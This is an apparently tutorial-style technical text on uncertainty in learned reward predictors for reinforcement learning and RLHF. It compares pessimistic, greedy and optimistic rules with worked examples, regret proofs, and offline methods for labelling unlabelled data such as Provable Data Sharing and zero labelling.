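# Pessimism and optimism about uncertain reward predictors

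## Reward predictors, their uncertainty and the two ways to act on it

In reinforcement learning, a program improves its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, by trying things out and collecting a numerical reward. For many tasks, nobody can write that reward as a formula. People can judge a cleaned room or a written answer, but training needs far more judgements than they have time to give. A reward predictor is a model trained on the judgements people did give. It estimates the reward of behaviour nobody has judged, and the policy then trains on those estimates. Language model researchers call it a reward model.

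A reward predictor fitted to few labels is wrong about some behaviour. Researchers can estimate how uncertain each predicted reward is and use that estimate in two opposite ways. Pessimism subtracts the uncertainty from the predicted reward, which keeps the policy away from rewards that may be errors but also from behaviour whose labels would improve the predictor the most. Optimism adds the uncertainty, which leads the policy to try that informative behaviour but also to pursue rewards that may be errors.

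### Scores and comparisons

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) calls this setting semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of its episodes (an episode is one complete attempt at the task), but its performance on every episode counts. One remedy the paper proposes is to train a predictor on the labelled episodes and use it to estimate the reward on the others, with some allowance for the lower confidence in those estimates. This section discusses how to make that allowance.

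A year later, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built a working version for simulated robots and Atari games. Three processes ran at the same time: the policy acted and trained on predicted reward, people compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of its behaviour, and the predictor trained on all the comparisons so far. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. With 700 labels, the method nearly matched ordinary training on the true reward across a set of simulated robotics tasks. Fitting a predictor to human judgements and training a policy on that predictor is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

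One of the two forms of label is a scalar, a number that an expert assigns to an episode or a single step. Fitting a predictor to these numbers is ordinary regression. *The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) minimises the squared difference between predicted and labelled reward, plus a small penalty on large parameters. The fitted predictor can then score the unlabelled data. The choice of episodes to label matters a good deal. According to *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning* (2020), people often annotate demonstrations first when supervision is scarce, because these show the most informative behaviour. That is sensible, but a predictor trained mostly on competent demonstrations has little data for estimating the reward of failures.

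The other form is a pairwise preference. The labeller sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one. To turn picks into rewards, researchers nearly always assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. For a prompt x and responses y₁ and y₂ with rewards r(x, y₁) and r(x, y₂), the probability that the labeller prefers y₁ is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))].

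Two options with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen. An option whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. Training searches for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable by minimising the sum of −log P over them, where P is the predicted probability of each choice.

Only the difference between the two rewards enters the formula. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no comparison, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of the rewards. Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024) remove this ambiguity in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* by requiring that the reward average zero under a fixed distribution of responses. Without a constraint of this kind, a bound on the reward of a single response means little.

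Each comparison also carries at most one bit of information, as Zhou and Biyik (2026) point out in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*. Researchers still use comparisons because people find it easier to be consistent about which of two clips is better than about how good a clip is. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, predicting comparisons worked much better than predicting scores on the robotics tasks, but neither was consistently better on Atari.

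### Missing labels and noisy labels

A predictor can be unsure about a comparison for two quite different reasons. Perhaps it has seen too few labels of that kind. Or perhaps people really do disagree, or slip, so that the next label would be close to random however many came before it. The technical terms are epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Write Y for the label (1 if the labeller picks the first response, 0 otherwise) and θ for the parameters of the reward function. The total variance of Y then splits exactly in two:

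Var(Y) = Var over θ of E[Y | θ] + average over θ of Var(Y | θ).

The first term is the part due to missing labels. Two comparisons can both have a prediction of 50% but differ in this term. In the first comparison, every reward function consistent with the data gives 50%, so the first term is 0, the second is 0.25, and all the uncertainty is noise. In the second comparison, half of the plausible reward functions give 90% and half give 10%. The total is still 0.25, but 0.16 comes from missing labels and 0.09 from noise. More labels would settle whether 90% or 10% is right in the second comparison, but would reduce almost none of the uncertainty in the first.

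Throughout, μ is the mean estimate of the reward, and σ is the standard deviation of the predicted reward that comes from missing labels. Keeping noise out of σ matters most for optimism. If the policy earned a bonus for noise, it would keep returning to responses that labellers choose between at random, because more labels would never shrink the bonus. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for estimating σ, notes that the Bradley-Terry model separates noise from the reward by assumption, placing all the randomness in the labeller's choice. Real labellers sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random.

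Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) observe in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* that standard training supplies only μ, so estimating σ requires an additional method. The most common is to train an ensemble of predictors from different random starting points or on different resamplings of the labels, then use their average as μ and their standard deviation as σ. The members agree where labels are plentiful and tend to disagree elsewhere. Because comparisons only provide information about differences in reward, members can also differ by a meaningless constant, which inflates σ. The ensembles in *RewardUQ* therefore include a training term that pulls each member's rewards towards zero. The main alternative is a Bayesian last layer. A language model turns the prompt and response into a list of features z, and the reward is a weighted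 sum of those features. Using a Gaussian distribution over the weights, instead of a single best set, gives σ² = zᵀH⁻¹z, where the matrix H adds up contributions from the feature differences of all the labelled pairs, plus a term for the prior. A response gets a large σ if its features point in a direction along which the labelled pairs hardly differed.

These uncertainty estimates are rough, and their errors affect both pessimistic and optimistic methods. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, found that ensemble disagreement predicted a reward model's errors only moderately well on synthetic data, and that using it to choose which comparisons to label brought no significant gain on real human data. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, put the relative error of a five-member ensemble's estimate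 of σ² at about 71%. *RewardUQ* tested ensembles, a Bayesian last layer and a dropout method on newer language models and found that none was consistently best. Model size and the choice of starting model mattered more than the method. Hu and colleagues show that, when rewards are linear in known features, unlabelled behaviour data can reveal how the environment responds to actions but does not reduce uncertainty about the reward.

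### Two bounds, three choices

From μ and σ come two bounds on the true reward:

lower confidence bound = μ − kσ, upper confidence bound = μ + kσ.

The confidence multiplier k sets how far the bounds lie from the mean μ, and is meant to be large enough that the true reward falls between them with high probability. If the errors followed a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the true reward for a single response would lie above the lower bound about 84% of the time at k = 1 and 98% at k = 2. A pessimistic rule chooses behaviour by the lower bound, an optimistic rule by the upper bound, and a greedy rule by μ.

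Suppose a policy must choose between three responses to a prompt. Response A resembles many that people have labelled. B is somewhat unusual. C is of a kind that labellers have hardly seen. With k = 1 the numbers are these:

| Response | μ | σ | μ − σ | μ + σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

Using the same predictor, pessimism picks A, the greedy rule picks B and optimism picks C. When k is below 0.6, all three rules pick B, because the correction is too small to outweigh B's higher mean.

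Regret is the reward lost compared with the best available policy, in one decision or summed over many. Suppose the true rewards of A and B equal their means. If C's true reward is 0.20, then B is best, and the optimist's regret is 0.50 while the pessimist's is 0.10. If C's true reward is 0.95, the optimist has no regret, and the pessimist loses 0.35 each time the same choice comes up, for as long as nobody tries C.

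### The KL-regularised objective

In RLHF a language model seldom just picks the response with the highest score. It starts as a reference policy, usually a model that has already learned to imitate good answers, and training charges it for moving away. The charge uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a policy π and reference policy π_ref is the average, over responses drawn from π, of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. Training maximises

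J(π) = average of r(x, y) under π − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where a larger coefficient β keeps the policy closer to the reference. The best policy has a closed form, which Cen and colleagues state as

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

with Z(x) the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, put the logarithm of this formula into J. For a single prompt the objective becomes β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest, at zero, exactly when π equals π*.

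So the optimum is random, and it reweights the reference policy by exp(reward/β). Suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C a third each and β is 0.1. The three rules then produce these policies:

| Reward in the formula | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ − σ (pessimism) | 62% | 37% | 1% |
| μ (greedy) | 23% | 63% | 14% |
| μ + σ (optimism) | 2% | 26% | 72% |

Raising β to 1 flattens the greedy policy to 33%, 36% and 31%, barely different from the reference policy. The formula also multiplies by the reference probability, so a response that the reference policy never gives keeps a probability of zero, however high its upper bound is.

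Developers commonly use the KL penalty to limit overoptimisation, in which predicted reward keeps rising while true reward stalls or falls. The reference is typically the initial model, held fixed, although some recipes update it during training, according to *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026). The penalty and σ both discourage strange responses, but they measure different things. The KL penalty measures how far the policy has moved from the reference and does not reflect which responses people have labelled.

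Coverage describes how well the labelled data represent the behaviour of the policy being judged. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, divides how often the best policy visits each situation by how often the data contain it, and takes the largest ratio. If the data never contain something the best policy does, the ratio is infinite and no method can reliably improve the policy from those data alone without further assumptions. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) uses an average instead of a maximum. It takes the square root of the mean squared ratio between the trained policy's distribution and that of the data used to train the reward model. The result is 1 when the two distributions match and 10 when the policy is confined to one hundredth of the training distribution. With preference data, a comparison gives information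 only about the pair compared, so *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) defines coverage for pairs of policies.

### Will anyone label what the policy does?

The right rule depends on whether people will label the chosen behaviour afterwards and whether the policy will then train again on the new labels. Neither the table of A, B and C nor the predictor contains this information.

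If C will not be labelled, or its label will arrive after the last training run, a wrong guess about C stays wrong for as long as the policy is in use. Choosing by the lower bound at least limits how far the choice can fall short of expectations. The argument for optimism is that, if C will be labelled in time for more training, a poor result affects only one round, while the label improves every later choice among similar responses.

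Cen and colleagues choose between optimism and pessimism with a single sign in their training objective. They set it to favour high-value reward functions when new comparisons will keep arriving from the current policy, and reverse it when the dataset is fixed. Steier reports the same division across reinforcement learning, with bonuses for uncertainty when the agent gathers its own data and penalties when it is given the data. Some papers, including *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, defend the greedy rule in both settings with an argument based on the KL penalty.

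In one variant of an early experiment, Christiano and colleagues collected comparison labels only at the start of training and used the mean reward estimate with no correction for uncertainty. The policy moved on to behaviour that the initial labels did not represent, and the predictor captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, some of the agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same rally endlessly.

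## Why a lower bound protects a policy when no new labels will come

A policy that maximises predicted reward favours behaviour whose reward the predictor has overestimated, so the predictor's errors on that behaviour do not average out the way random errors largely would. When the set of labels is final, nothing later corrects the choice.

### Maximisation selects overestimates

Suppose a policy must choose among 100 responses whose true rewards are all 0.5. The predictor's errors are independent and follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, so no single estimate is biased. The highest of the 100 estimates still averages about 0.75, because the highest of 100 draws from a bell curve averages 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. With 10 responses the highest estimate averages 0.65, and with 1,000 it averages 0.82.

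When all responses are equally good, the policy gets a reward of 0.5 whichever one it picks, and only the forecast is wrong. The policy loses reward when options differ both in quality and in how many labels they have. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, study options that people have tried different numbers of times. The typical error of an average of n labels is proportional to 1/√n, so an option with a single label can have the highest estimate merely because of error.

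If 50 of the 100 responses have a true reward of 0.3 and an error with standard deviation 0.3, the highest estimate among them averages about 0.97, against 0.72 among the 50 good ones. The greedy rule picks a worse response about 97% of the time and loses 0.2 in true reward each time. Choosing the response with the highest μ − 3σ picks a worse one about 2% of the time.

Jin and colleagues call the cause a spurious correlation, because the policy and the errors come from the same data. If the policy were fixed before anyone looked at the labels, the errors would average zero.

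### The guarantee and its proof

Let w = kσ be the width, the distance from the mean estimate to either bound, and let L = μ − w be the lower bound. For any quantity f that depends on the prompt and response, write f(π) for its average when policy π gives the responses. The proof has two premises:

- The interval is valid: for every prompt and response, the true reward r lies between μ − w and μ + w.
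- The pessimistic policy π̂ has the highest L(π̂) of all the policies under consideration.

For any comparison policy π, such as the best one, the loss from using π̂ instead of π is r(π) − r(π̂), which satisfies the following chain.

| Step | Reason |
|---|---|
| r(π) − r(π̂) ≤ r(π) − L(π̂) | L is never above r on the responses π̂ gives |
| ≤ r(π) − L(π) | π̂ has the highest average L |
| = r(π) − μ(π) + w(π) | definition of L |
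| ≤ 2w(π) | r is at most w above μ on the responses π gives |

So the loss is at most twice the width on the comparison policy's behaviour, regardless of the widths on other behaviour. A response that labellers have never seen can have an enormous σ without weakening the guarantee, provided that the comparison policy does not give it. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the guarantee limits the pessimistic rule's loss against B to 2 × 0.20 = 0.40, however large the σ of C is, and the actual loss was 0.10.

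By similar arguments, the greedy rule loses at most w(π) + w(π̂) and the optimistic rule loses at most 2w(π̂), where π̂ is now the policy each rule selects. These bounds are useful only if the selected behaviour has plenty of labels, and both rules can select behaviour that has almost none.

The interval's lower bound, L, has to hold on every response, because nobody knows in advance which responses π̂ will give, while the upper bound only has to hold on the comparison policy's responses. If L is too high by an average of e on the responses π̂ gives, the limit on the loss rises to 2w(π) + e.

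This e is unlikely to be a typical error, because maximising L favours responses whose lower bound is too high, just as maximising μ favours overestimates. With bell-curve errors and k = 2, a single lower bound lies above the true reward about 2% of the time, but among 100 independent responses, at least one does so about 90% of the time. The multiplier k therefore has to grow with the number of responses. The proof still holds if the interval is too wide, but 2w(π) may then be too large to be useful.

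Jin and colleagues prove the guarantee for tasks with several steps, where the limit is twice the sum of the widths along the comparison policy's path. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step and subtracts a width from each estimated value. When people give choices instead of rewards, the width must also allow for errors in the reward predictor. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2023) constructs such a width and shows that the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the standard rate for pessimistic methods that observe rewards directly.

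### A valid width when the reward is linear

The proof assumes a width that is valid for all responses at once, and a linear reward makes it possible to construct one. Suppose r = θᵀz, a weighted sum of known features z with unknown weights θ. Given scalar labels r₁, …, rₙ, ridge regression minimises the squared prediction error plus a penalty of ρ times the squared length of the weights. The solution is

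θ̂ = H⁻¹ Σ zᵢrᵢ, with H = Σ zᵢzᵢᵀ + ρI,

where I is the identity matrix and H is the regularised design matrix, a record of which feature directions the labels cover. The mean estimate is μ = θ̂ᵀz, and the width has the same form as with a Bayesian last layer:

w = k √(zᵀH⁻¹z).

The error of a prediction is zᵀ(θ̂ − θ). By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, its size is at most

√(zᵀH⁻¹z) × √((θ̂ − θ)ᵀH(θ̂ − θ)).

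The factor containing θ̂ − θ is the same for every response, so if it is at most k, the interval is valid for all of them, including those nobody has labelled. Jin and colleagues prove that a suitable k exists for any chosen failure probability, although their formula for k contains an unspecified constant.

Suppose ρ = 1 and people have labelled 99 responses with features (1, 0) and 3 with features (0, 1). Then H has 100 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The value of √(zᵀH⁻¹z) is 0.10 for (1, 0) and 0.50 for (0, 1). It is 0.51 for a response with both features, and nearly all of that comes from the rare feature.

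### Uncertainty relative to a reference when the labels are comparisons

Comparisons only provide information about differences in reward, so the matrix H has to be built from feature differences. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, fit θ to the recorded choices under the Bradley-Terry model. They then apply pessimism with a matrix that, up to scaling, is

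H = Σ (zᵢ − zᵢ′)(zᵢ − zᵢ′)ᵀ + ρI,

where zᵢ and zᵢ′ are the features of the two responses in comparison i.

The earlier width can be far too large when used with this matrix. Zhu and colleagues give the example of two responses with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Their difference is (0, 1), so comparing them gives no information about the first feature. With 100 comparisons and ρ = 0.01, the labels determine quite accurately which response is better and by how much, but √(zᵀH⁻¹z) is still about 10 for the response (1, 1), and it grows without limit as ρ approaches zero.

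The remedy is to measure uncertainty relative to a reference feature vector v:

w = k √((z − v)ᵀH⁻¹(z − v)).

With v = (1, 0), the square root for the response (1, 1) falls from 10 to 0.1. Subtracting θᵀv from every reward changes every policy's expected reward by the same amount, so the policies' ranking stays the same and the proof still holds with the shifted rewards. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as v.

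The required k also depends on how predictable the labellers' choices are. It grows with 1/γ, where γ is the lowest slope of the Bradley-Terry curve over the reward differences that the model allows. The slope is 0.25 when two responses have equal rewards and about 0.007 when their rewards differ by 5. If labellers almost always pick the better response, we can learn little from their choices about how much better it is.

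Zhu and colleagues also construct a case in which the greedy rule fails however many labels it has. Leaving out a third feature that is zero for every option, the four options are:

| Option | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | −0.9 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | −1.0 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.1 |

All but one of the n comparisons are between options 1 and 2, and the last is between options 2 and 3. In that last comparison, the labeller picks option 2, the worse one, with probability 27%. When that happens, the fitted weight on the first feature is positive, so the greedy rule picks option 1 or 2 and loses at least 1.0. Its average loss stays above 0.1 for every n, because more comparisons between options 1 and 2 give no information about the first feature.

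When option 3 is the reference instead, the n − 1 comparisons make option 4's width small, because option 4 differs from option 3 exactly as option 1 differs from option 2. Options 1 and 2 keep a large width because only one comparison gives information about their first feature. The pessimistic rule's loss then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, typically take v to be the average feature vector of a reference policy. One of the two penalties they analyse computes a single width from the policy's average features. With this choice of v, the reference policy's own width is exactly zero. The guarantee is then that, with high probability, the trained policy is at least as good as the reference policy on the KL-regularised objective, no matter how poor the coverage is.

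Their alternative is to subtract a separate width from the reward of each response. This is easy to use with standard training methods, but the average penalty is at least as large because deviations from v in opposite directions no longer cancel. The reference policy's width is also no longer zero in general, so the promise of no loss against it disappears. With the KL penalty in the objective J, this version satisfies

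J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ 2w(π) − β × KL(π ‖ π̂).

The extra term comes from the step in the proof where π̂ maximises the lower bound. With a KL penalty, any other policy π falls short of π̂ in that step by exactly β × KL(π ‖ π̂).

All of this assumes that rewards are linear in fixed features. For nonlinear rewards, Zhu and colleagues' error bound contains a term that does not shrink as labels accumulate, and they leave removing it as an open problem. The ensembles that practitioners use with language models have no proof of validity either, and the evidence on their accuracy is discouraging. For such models, the guarantee describes what a valid width would achieve but gives no reason to believe that a given σ provides one.

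### The objection that optimism is just as good in the worst case

Both Jin and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues prove that pessimism is close to the best possible method in the worst case. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, show that, in the simplest setting, this is a weak recommendation. The setting is a batch bandit: a list of m options, a fixed number of labels nᵢ for each, and a single choice to make. They consider every rule that picks the option with the highest value of

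average label + α/√nᵢ.

A negative α gives pessimism, zero gives the greedy rule and a positive α gives optimism. No rule can reduce its worst-case regret below a constant times 1/√n_min, where n_min is the number of labels on the option with the fewest. Every α in the usual confidence range, positive or negative, keeps worst-case regret below 12√(log(m/δ)/n_min), where δ is a small failure probability. The two bounds differ only by a constant and a logarithmic factor, so worst-case regret does not distinguish the three rules.

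Suppose one option has 10,000 labels and another has 4, and both average 0.5. The true reward of the option with 4 labels may well be 0.3 or 0.7. The pessimistic rule avoids that option and loses 0.2 if its true reward is 0.7. The optimistic rule picks it and loses 0.2 if its true reward is 0.3. No method that uses only these labels can rule out both losses.

For bandits that keep collecting data, researchers look for algorithms that come close to the best achievable performance on every problem, not only on the hardest. Xiao and colleagues prove that no algorithm can meet this stricter criterion in the batch setting. For any rule, there are problems on which it loses arbitrarily many times more than another rule with equally good worst-case regret.

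In the example of 100 responses, the greedy rule does better if the true reward of the 50 uncertain responses is 0.7 instead of 0.3 and everything else stays the same. It then picks one of them almost every time, while the rule based on μ − 3σ does so only about 60% of the time and gets 0.2 less reward otherwise.

The objection is sound. The guarantee of 2w(π) holds, but it does not imply that pessimism loses less than other methods on a particular problem. If the best behaviour has few labels, 2w(π) is large and the guarantee is weak.

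### Criteria that favour pessimism

The case for pessimism therefore needs a basis other than the unrestricted worst case. One approach is to limit the worst case to certain datasets. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, do this by fixing coverage, measured as before by C*, the largest ratio of the best policy's frequencies to those in the data. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the pessimistic rule's loss in a bandit with N labels is at most of order √(C*/N). If the best option has n* labels, C* can be as small as N/n*, and the bound then becomes 1/√n*, the width on the best option. When C* is at least 2, no rule has a better worst-case rate, and the pessimistic rule achieves this rate without knowing C*. This is compatible with the result of Xiao and colleagues because their worst case includes data that barely contain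 the best option.

Rashidinejad and colleagues also find an exception for a single repeated decision with near-expert data. If the best option accounts for more than half of the data, imitating the data by picking the most common option is better than pessimism, and its loss falls exponentially in N. In problems with at least two contexts, which are closer to a language model answering many prompts, the pessimistic rule has the best possible rate at every level of coverage.

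Xiao and colleagues argue that pessimism does well under a much weaker condition than optimism, since it needs only one good option to have many labels, while optimism needs all the bad options to have many. Suppose a randomly chosen 5 of 10 options have unlimited labels and the other 5 have one each. The upper bound on regret is then lower for pessimism than for optimism with probability at least 99.6%. This calculation compares bounds, not actual losses, but pessimism also did well in their simulations, which compared three rules. With two options, pessimism and optimism were each best on half of the problems, and pessimism's share grew as the number of options increased.

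Their other argument weights each problem by dividing its regret by the difficulty of estimating the best option's reward when that option is known. This ratio never exceeds a constant times √(log N) for pessimism, but it can exceed any multiple of that for the greedy and optimistic rules. The result makes precise what the 2w(π) bound suggests, but the weighting favors pessimism because it discounts large losses when the best option is hard to evaluate, which is when pessimism does badly.

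In practice, comparison with the policy that collected the data is the more persuasive test, because that policy is often already in use and a replacement should at least not be worse. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari, 2025) measures regret against it. The bound on the pessimistic rule's regret follows almost immediately from the central guarantee. The data-collecting policy picks option i a fraction nᵢ/N of the time, and the width on that option is proportional to 1/√nᵢ, so the policy's average width is proportional to Σ√nᵢ/N. For a single decision, the optimistic rule's worst-case regret against the same policy is of order 1/√n_min. The table gives both quantities for 10 options and 10,000 labels, ignoring constants and logarithms.

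| Labels per option | Optimism: 1/√n_min | Pessimism: Σ√nᵢ/N |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 on each | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| 9,100 on one, 100 on each of the others | 0.100 | 0.019 |
| 1,111 on each of nine, 1 on the tenth | 1.000 | 0.030 |

The pessimistic and optimistic rules have equal bounds when the labels are perfectly balanced across options, and otherwise the pessimistic rule has the better bound. If even one option has few or no labels, the optimistic rule may pick it even when it is worse than everything the old policy did. Sentenac and colleagues find that pessimism's advantage shrinks if the policy can keep learning for many more rounds.

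The value of the protection depends on the old policy. If that policy already behaves well, avoiding a decline is a substantial benefit. If it behaves poorly and the data contain little good behaviour, a pessimistic policy can satisfy the guarantee and still be poor.

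## Scoring unlabelled episodes with a pessimistic reward

Recording behaviour often takes much less effort than judging it, so a dataset may contain good behaviour that nobody has labelled. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on recorded data alone and needs a reward for every step. It could use the unlabelled episodes if a pessimistic reward predictor filled in the missing rewards.

### Provable Data Sharing, step by step

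Hu and colleagues call their method Provable Data Sharing, or PDS. The data consist of transitions, each of which records a state, an action and the next state. People have labelled N₀ of them with a reward and left N₁ without one. Every true reward lies between 0 and a known maximum. The method has five steps:

1. Fit ridge regression to the labelled transitions. This gives the weights θ̂ and the matrix H, as in the previous section.
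2. For a transition with features z, compute the lower bound θ̂ᵀz − k√(zᵀH⁻¹z).
3. Replace a negative bound with 0. True rewards are never negative, so the result is still a lower bound, and a tighter one.
4. Write these values into the dataset as rewards.
5. Run pessimistic offline reinforcement learning on all N₀ + N₁ transitions.

The last step subtracts a second width, because the data also leave some doubt about where actions lead.

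To see the formula at work, take the earlier data with 99 labels on features (1, 0) and 3 on features (0, 1), where H has 100 and 4 on its diagonal. Suppose the labels add up to 40 for the first kind and 2.4 for the second. The fitted weights are then 40/100 = 0.40 and 2.4/4 = 0.60. For an unlabelled transition with features (0.6, 0.8),

μ = 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.72, and √(zᵀH⁻¹z) = √(0.36/100 + 0.64/4) = 0.40.

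The table compares its reward with that of an unlabelled transition of the common kind.

| Multiplier k | Features (1, 0) | Features (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 4.7 | 0 | 0 |

The greedy predictor rates the unusual transition far above the common one. At k = 1 they are about equal, and at k = 2 the order is reversed. The last row uses the k from Hu and colleagues' proof, for rewards between 0 and 1 and a 5% chance of failure. This k is very cautious because it allows for label noise as large as the whole reward range. The common transition would need about 150 labels of its kind before its pessimistic reward rose above 0.

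The proof bounds the loss against the best policy. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the scale of the rewards, the loss is at most

T²√(d³/(N₀C₀ + N₁C₁)) + T√(d²/(N₀C₀)).

Here d is the number of features and T is the effective number of steps in the task, 1/(1 − discount factor). C₀ and C₁ measure how well the labelled and unlabelled data cover the best policy's behaviour. Larger values mean better coverage, whereas a larger C* in the previous section meant worse coverage. If there are nine times as many unlabelled transitions as labelled ones and coverage is equal, the first term falls to 32% of its value without sharing. The second term does not depend on the number of unlabelled transitions.

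For neural networks, Hu and colleagues replace ridge regression with an ensemble of ten predictors. They take the lowest of the ten predictions, which is about 1.5σ below the mean if the predictions follow a bell curve, and subtract a further kσ. They set k to 25 times the relative drop in mean predicted reward from the labelled to the unlabelled data. If the means are 0.50 and 0.45, the drop is 10% and k is 2.5. The penalty is too small when the predictor overrates poor unlabelled data, because this reduces the measured drop.

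### Giving every unlabelled transition zero reward

*How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) tested a much cruder method that does surprisingly well. The method fits no reward predictor and gives every unlabelled transition the lowest reward possible in the task, which is set to 0 by rescaling. In four single-task tests with simulated robots, it beat a learned predictor every time and beat training on the labelled data alone in three.

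The largest gains came in a maze task with 10,000 labelled expert transitions. On a scale where an expert scores about 100, zero labelling scored 83 in the medium maze, training on the labelled data alone scored 17, and the learned predictor scored 0. The reward in this maze is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, so zero is the correct label for nearly every step. Offline reinforcement learning can learn from the unlabelled data which moves lead through the corridors, and from the labelled data that the goal is worth reaching.

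Zero labelling can also work when many of the zeros are wrong, as in one check by Yu and colleagues where about 60% of the unlabelled data succeeded at the task. One favourable case is a labelled set that is a random sample of all the data. If people have labelled 10% of the transitions of every kind, zero labelling multiplies the average reward of each kind by 0.1, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Yu and colleagues also point out that a zero never overstates a non-negative reward, whereas a learned predictor overstates some rewards, and training steers the policy towards those.

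Zero labelling is the limit of the PDS rule as labels become scarce. With no labels, H is the ridge penalty ρ times the identity matrix and θ̂ is zero. The lower bound is then −k|z|/√ρ, and the third step raises it to 0. PDS also approaches zero labelling as k grows without limit, for any number of labels. At k = 0 it is the ordinary predictor, so increasing k moves PDS from the ordinary predictor towards zero labelling.

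The argument depends on knowing the lowest possible reward. If rewards can fall to −1, the cautious constant label is −1, and a label of 0 may overstate the reward. Predictors trained on comparisons have no such minimum, because comparisons do not determine the absolute level of rewards.

Zero labelling fails when the zeros change which behaviour looks best. Suppose the labelled episodes contain a route worth 0.4 and the unlabelled ones contain a route worth 0.9. Zero labelling gives the second route a reward of 0, so the policy learns the first. Hu and colleagues show that the average reward error stays constant as long as the ratio of labelled to unlabelled data does, so adding more of both in the same proportion would not help.

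Their experiments on two simulated walking robots show both outcomes. Each test used 50,000 labelled and 100,000 unlabelled transitions, with one set from an expert and the other from a random policy.

| Robot | Labelled data | Unlabelled data | Zero reward | Learned predictor | PDS | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | expert | random | 53 | 28 | 43 | 18 |
| Hopper | random | expert | 4 | 85 | 92 | 40 |
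| Walker2d | expert | random | 26 | 3 | 40 | 23 |
| Walker2d | random | expert | 0 | 95 | 101 | 16 |

Zero labelling outperforms the learned predictor when the unlabelled data are poor but does much worse when they are good. PDS does well in both cases. Averaging ten predictors without a penalty scored only 19 on Walker2d with expert labels, which suggests that the penalty matters, not just the ensemble.

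The size of the benefit is less certain. Another table in the same paper reports a score of 78 for PDS in that setting, instead of 40. Training on the true rewards of all transitions did worse than PDS in every row, so the scores must reflect something besides the accuracy of the rewards.

Yu and colleagues got a very different result on Hopper, where zero labelling scored 96 with random labelled data and expert unlabelled data. A likely reason is that they had 10,000 random transitions and a million expert ones, so a policy that stayed close to the data would have imitated an expert. Their learning algorithm, conservative Q-learning, encourages staying close to the data by lowering the estimated value of actions that are rare in it. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, a third of the data was random, and the learning algorithm was implicit Q-learning.

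In the experiments of Yu and colleagues, zero labelling failed most clearly when the labelled data were of medium quality and the unlabelled data were random. It scored 10, compared with 29 for the labelled data alone and 39 with true rewards everywhere. The unlabelled data were useful, but the wrong labels more than cancelled the benefit. Keeping only the unlabelled transitions with a high estimated value raised the score to 33.

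### Rewards that are not linear in known features

The proof for PDS assumes that both rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features. Lai, Chang and Wu (2024), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data Sharing through Kernel Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, relax this with kernel ridge regression. A kernel is a formula for the similarity of two transitions, and the labels of similar transitions count for more in the prediction. With a single label y, a ridge penalty of 1 and a similarity s between 0 and 1, the lower bound is

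sy/2 − k√(1 − s²/2).

For a transition unlike the labelled one, s is 0 and the bound is −k, which the method again raises to 0. So the kernel version also becomes zero labelling when labels are scarce.

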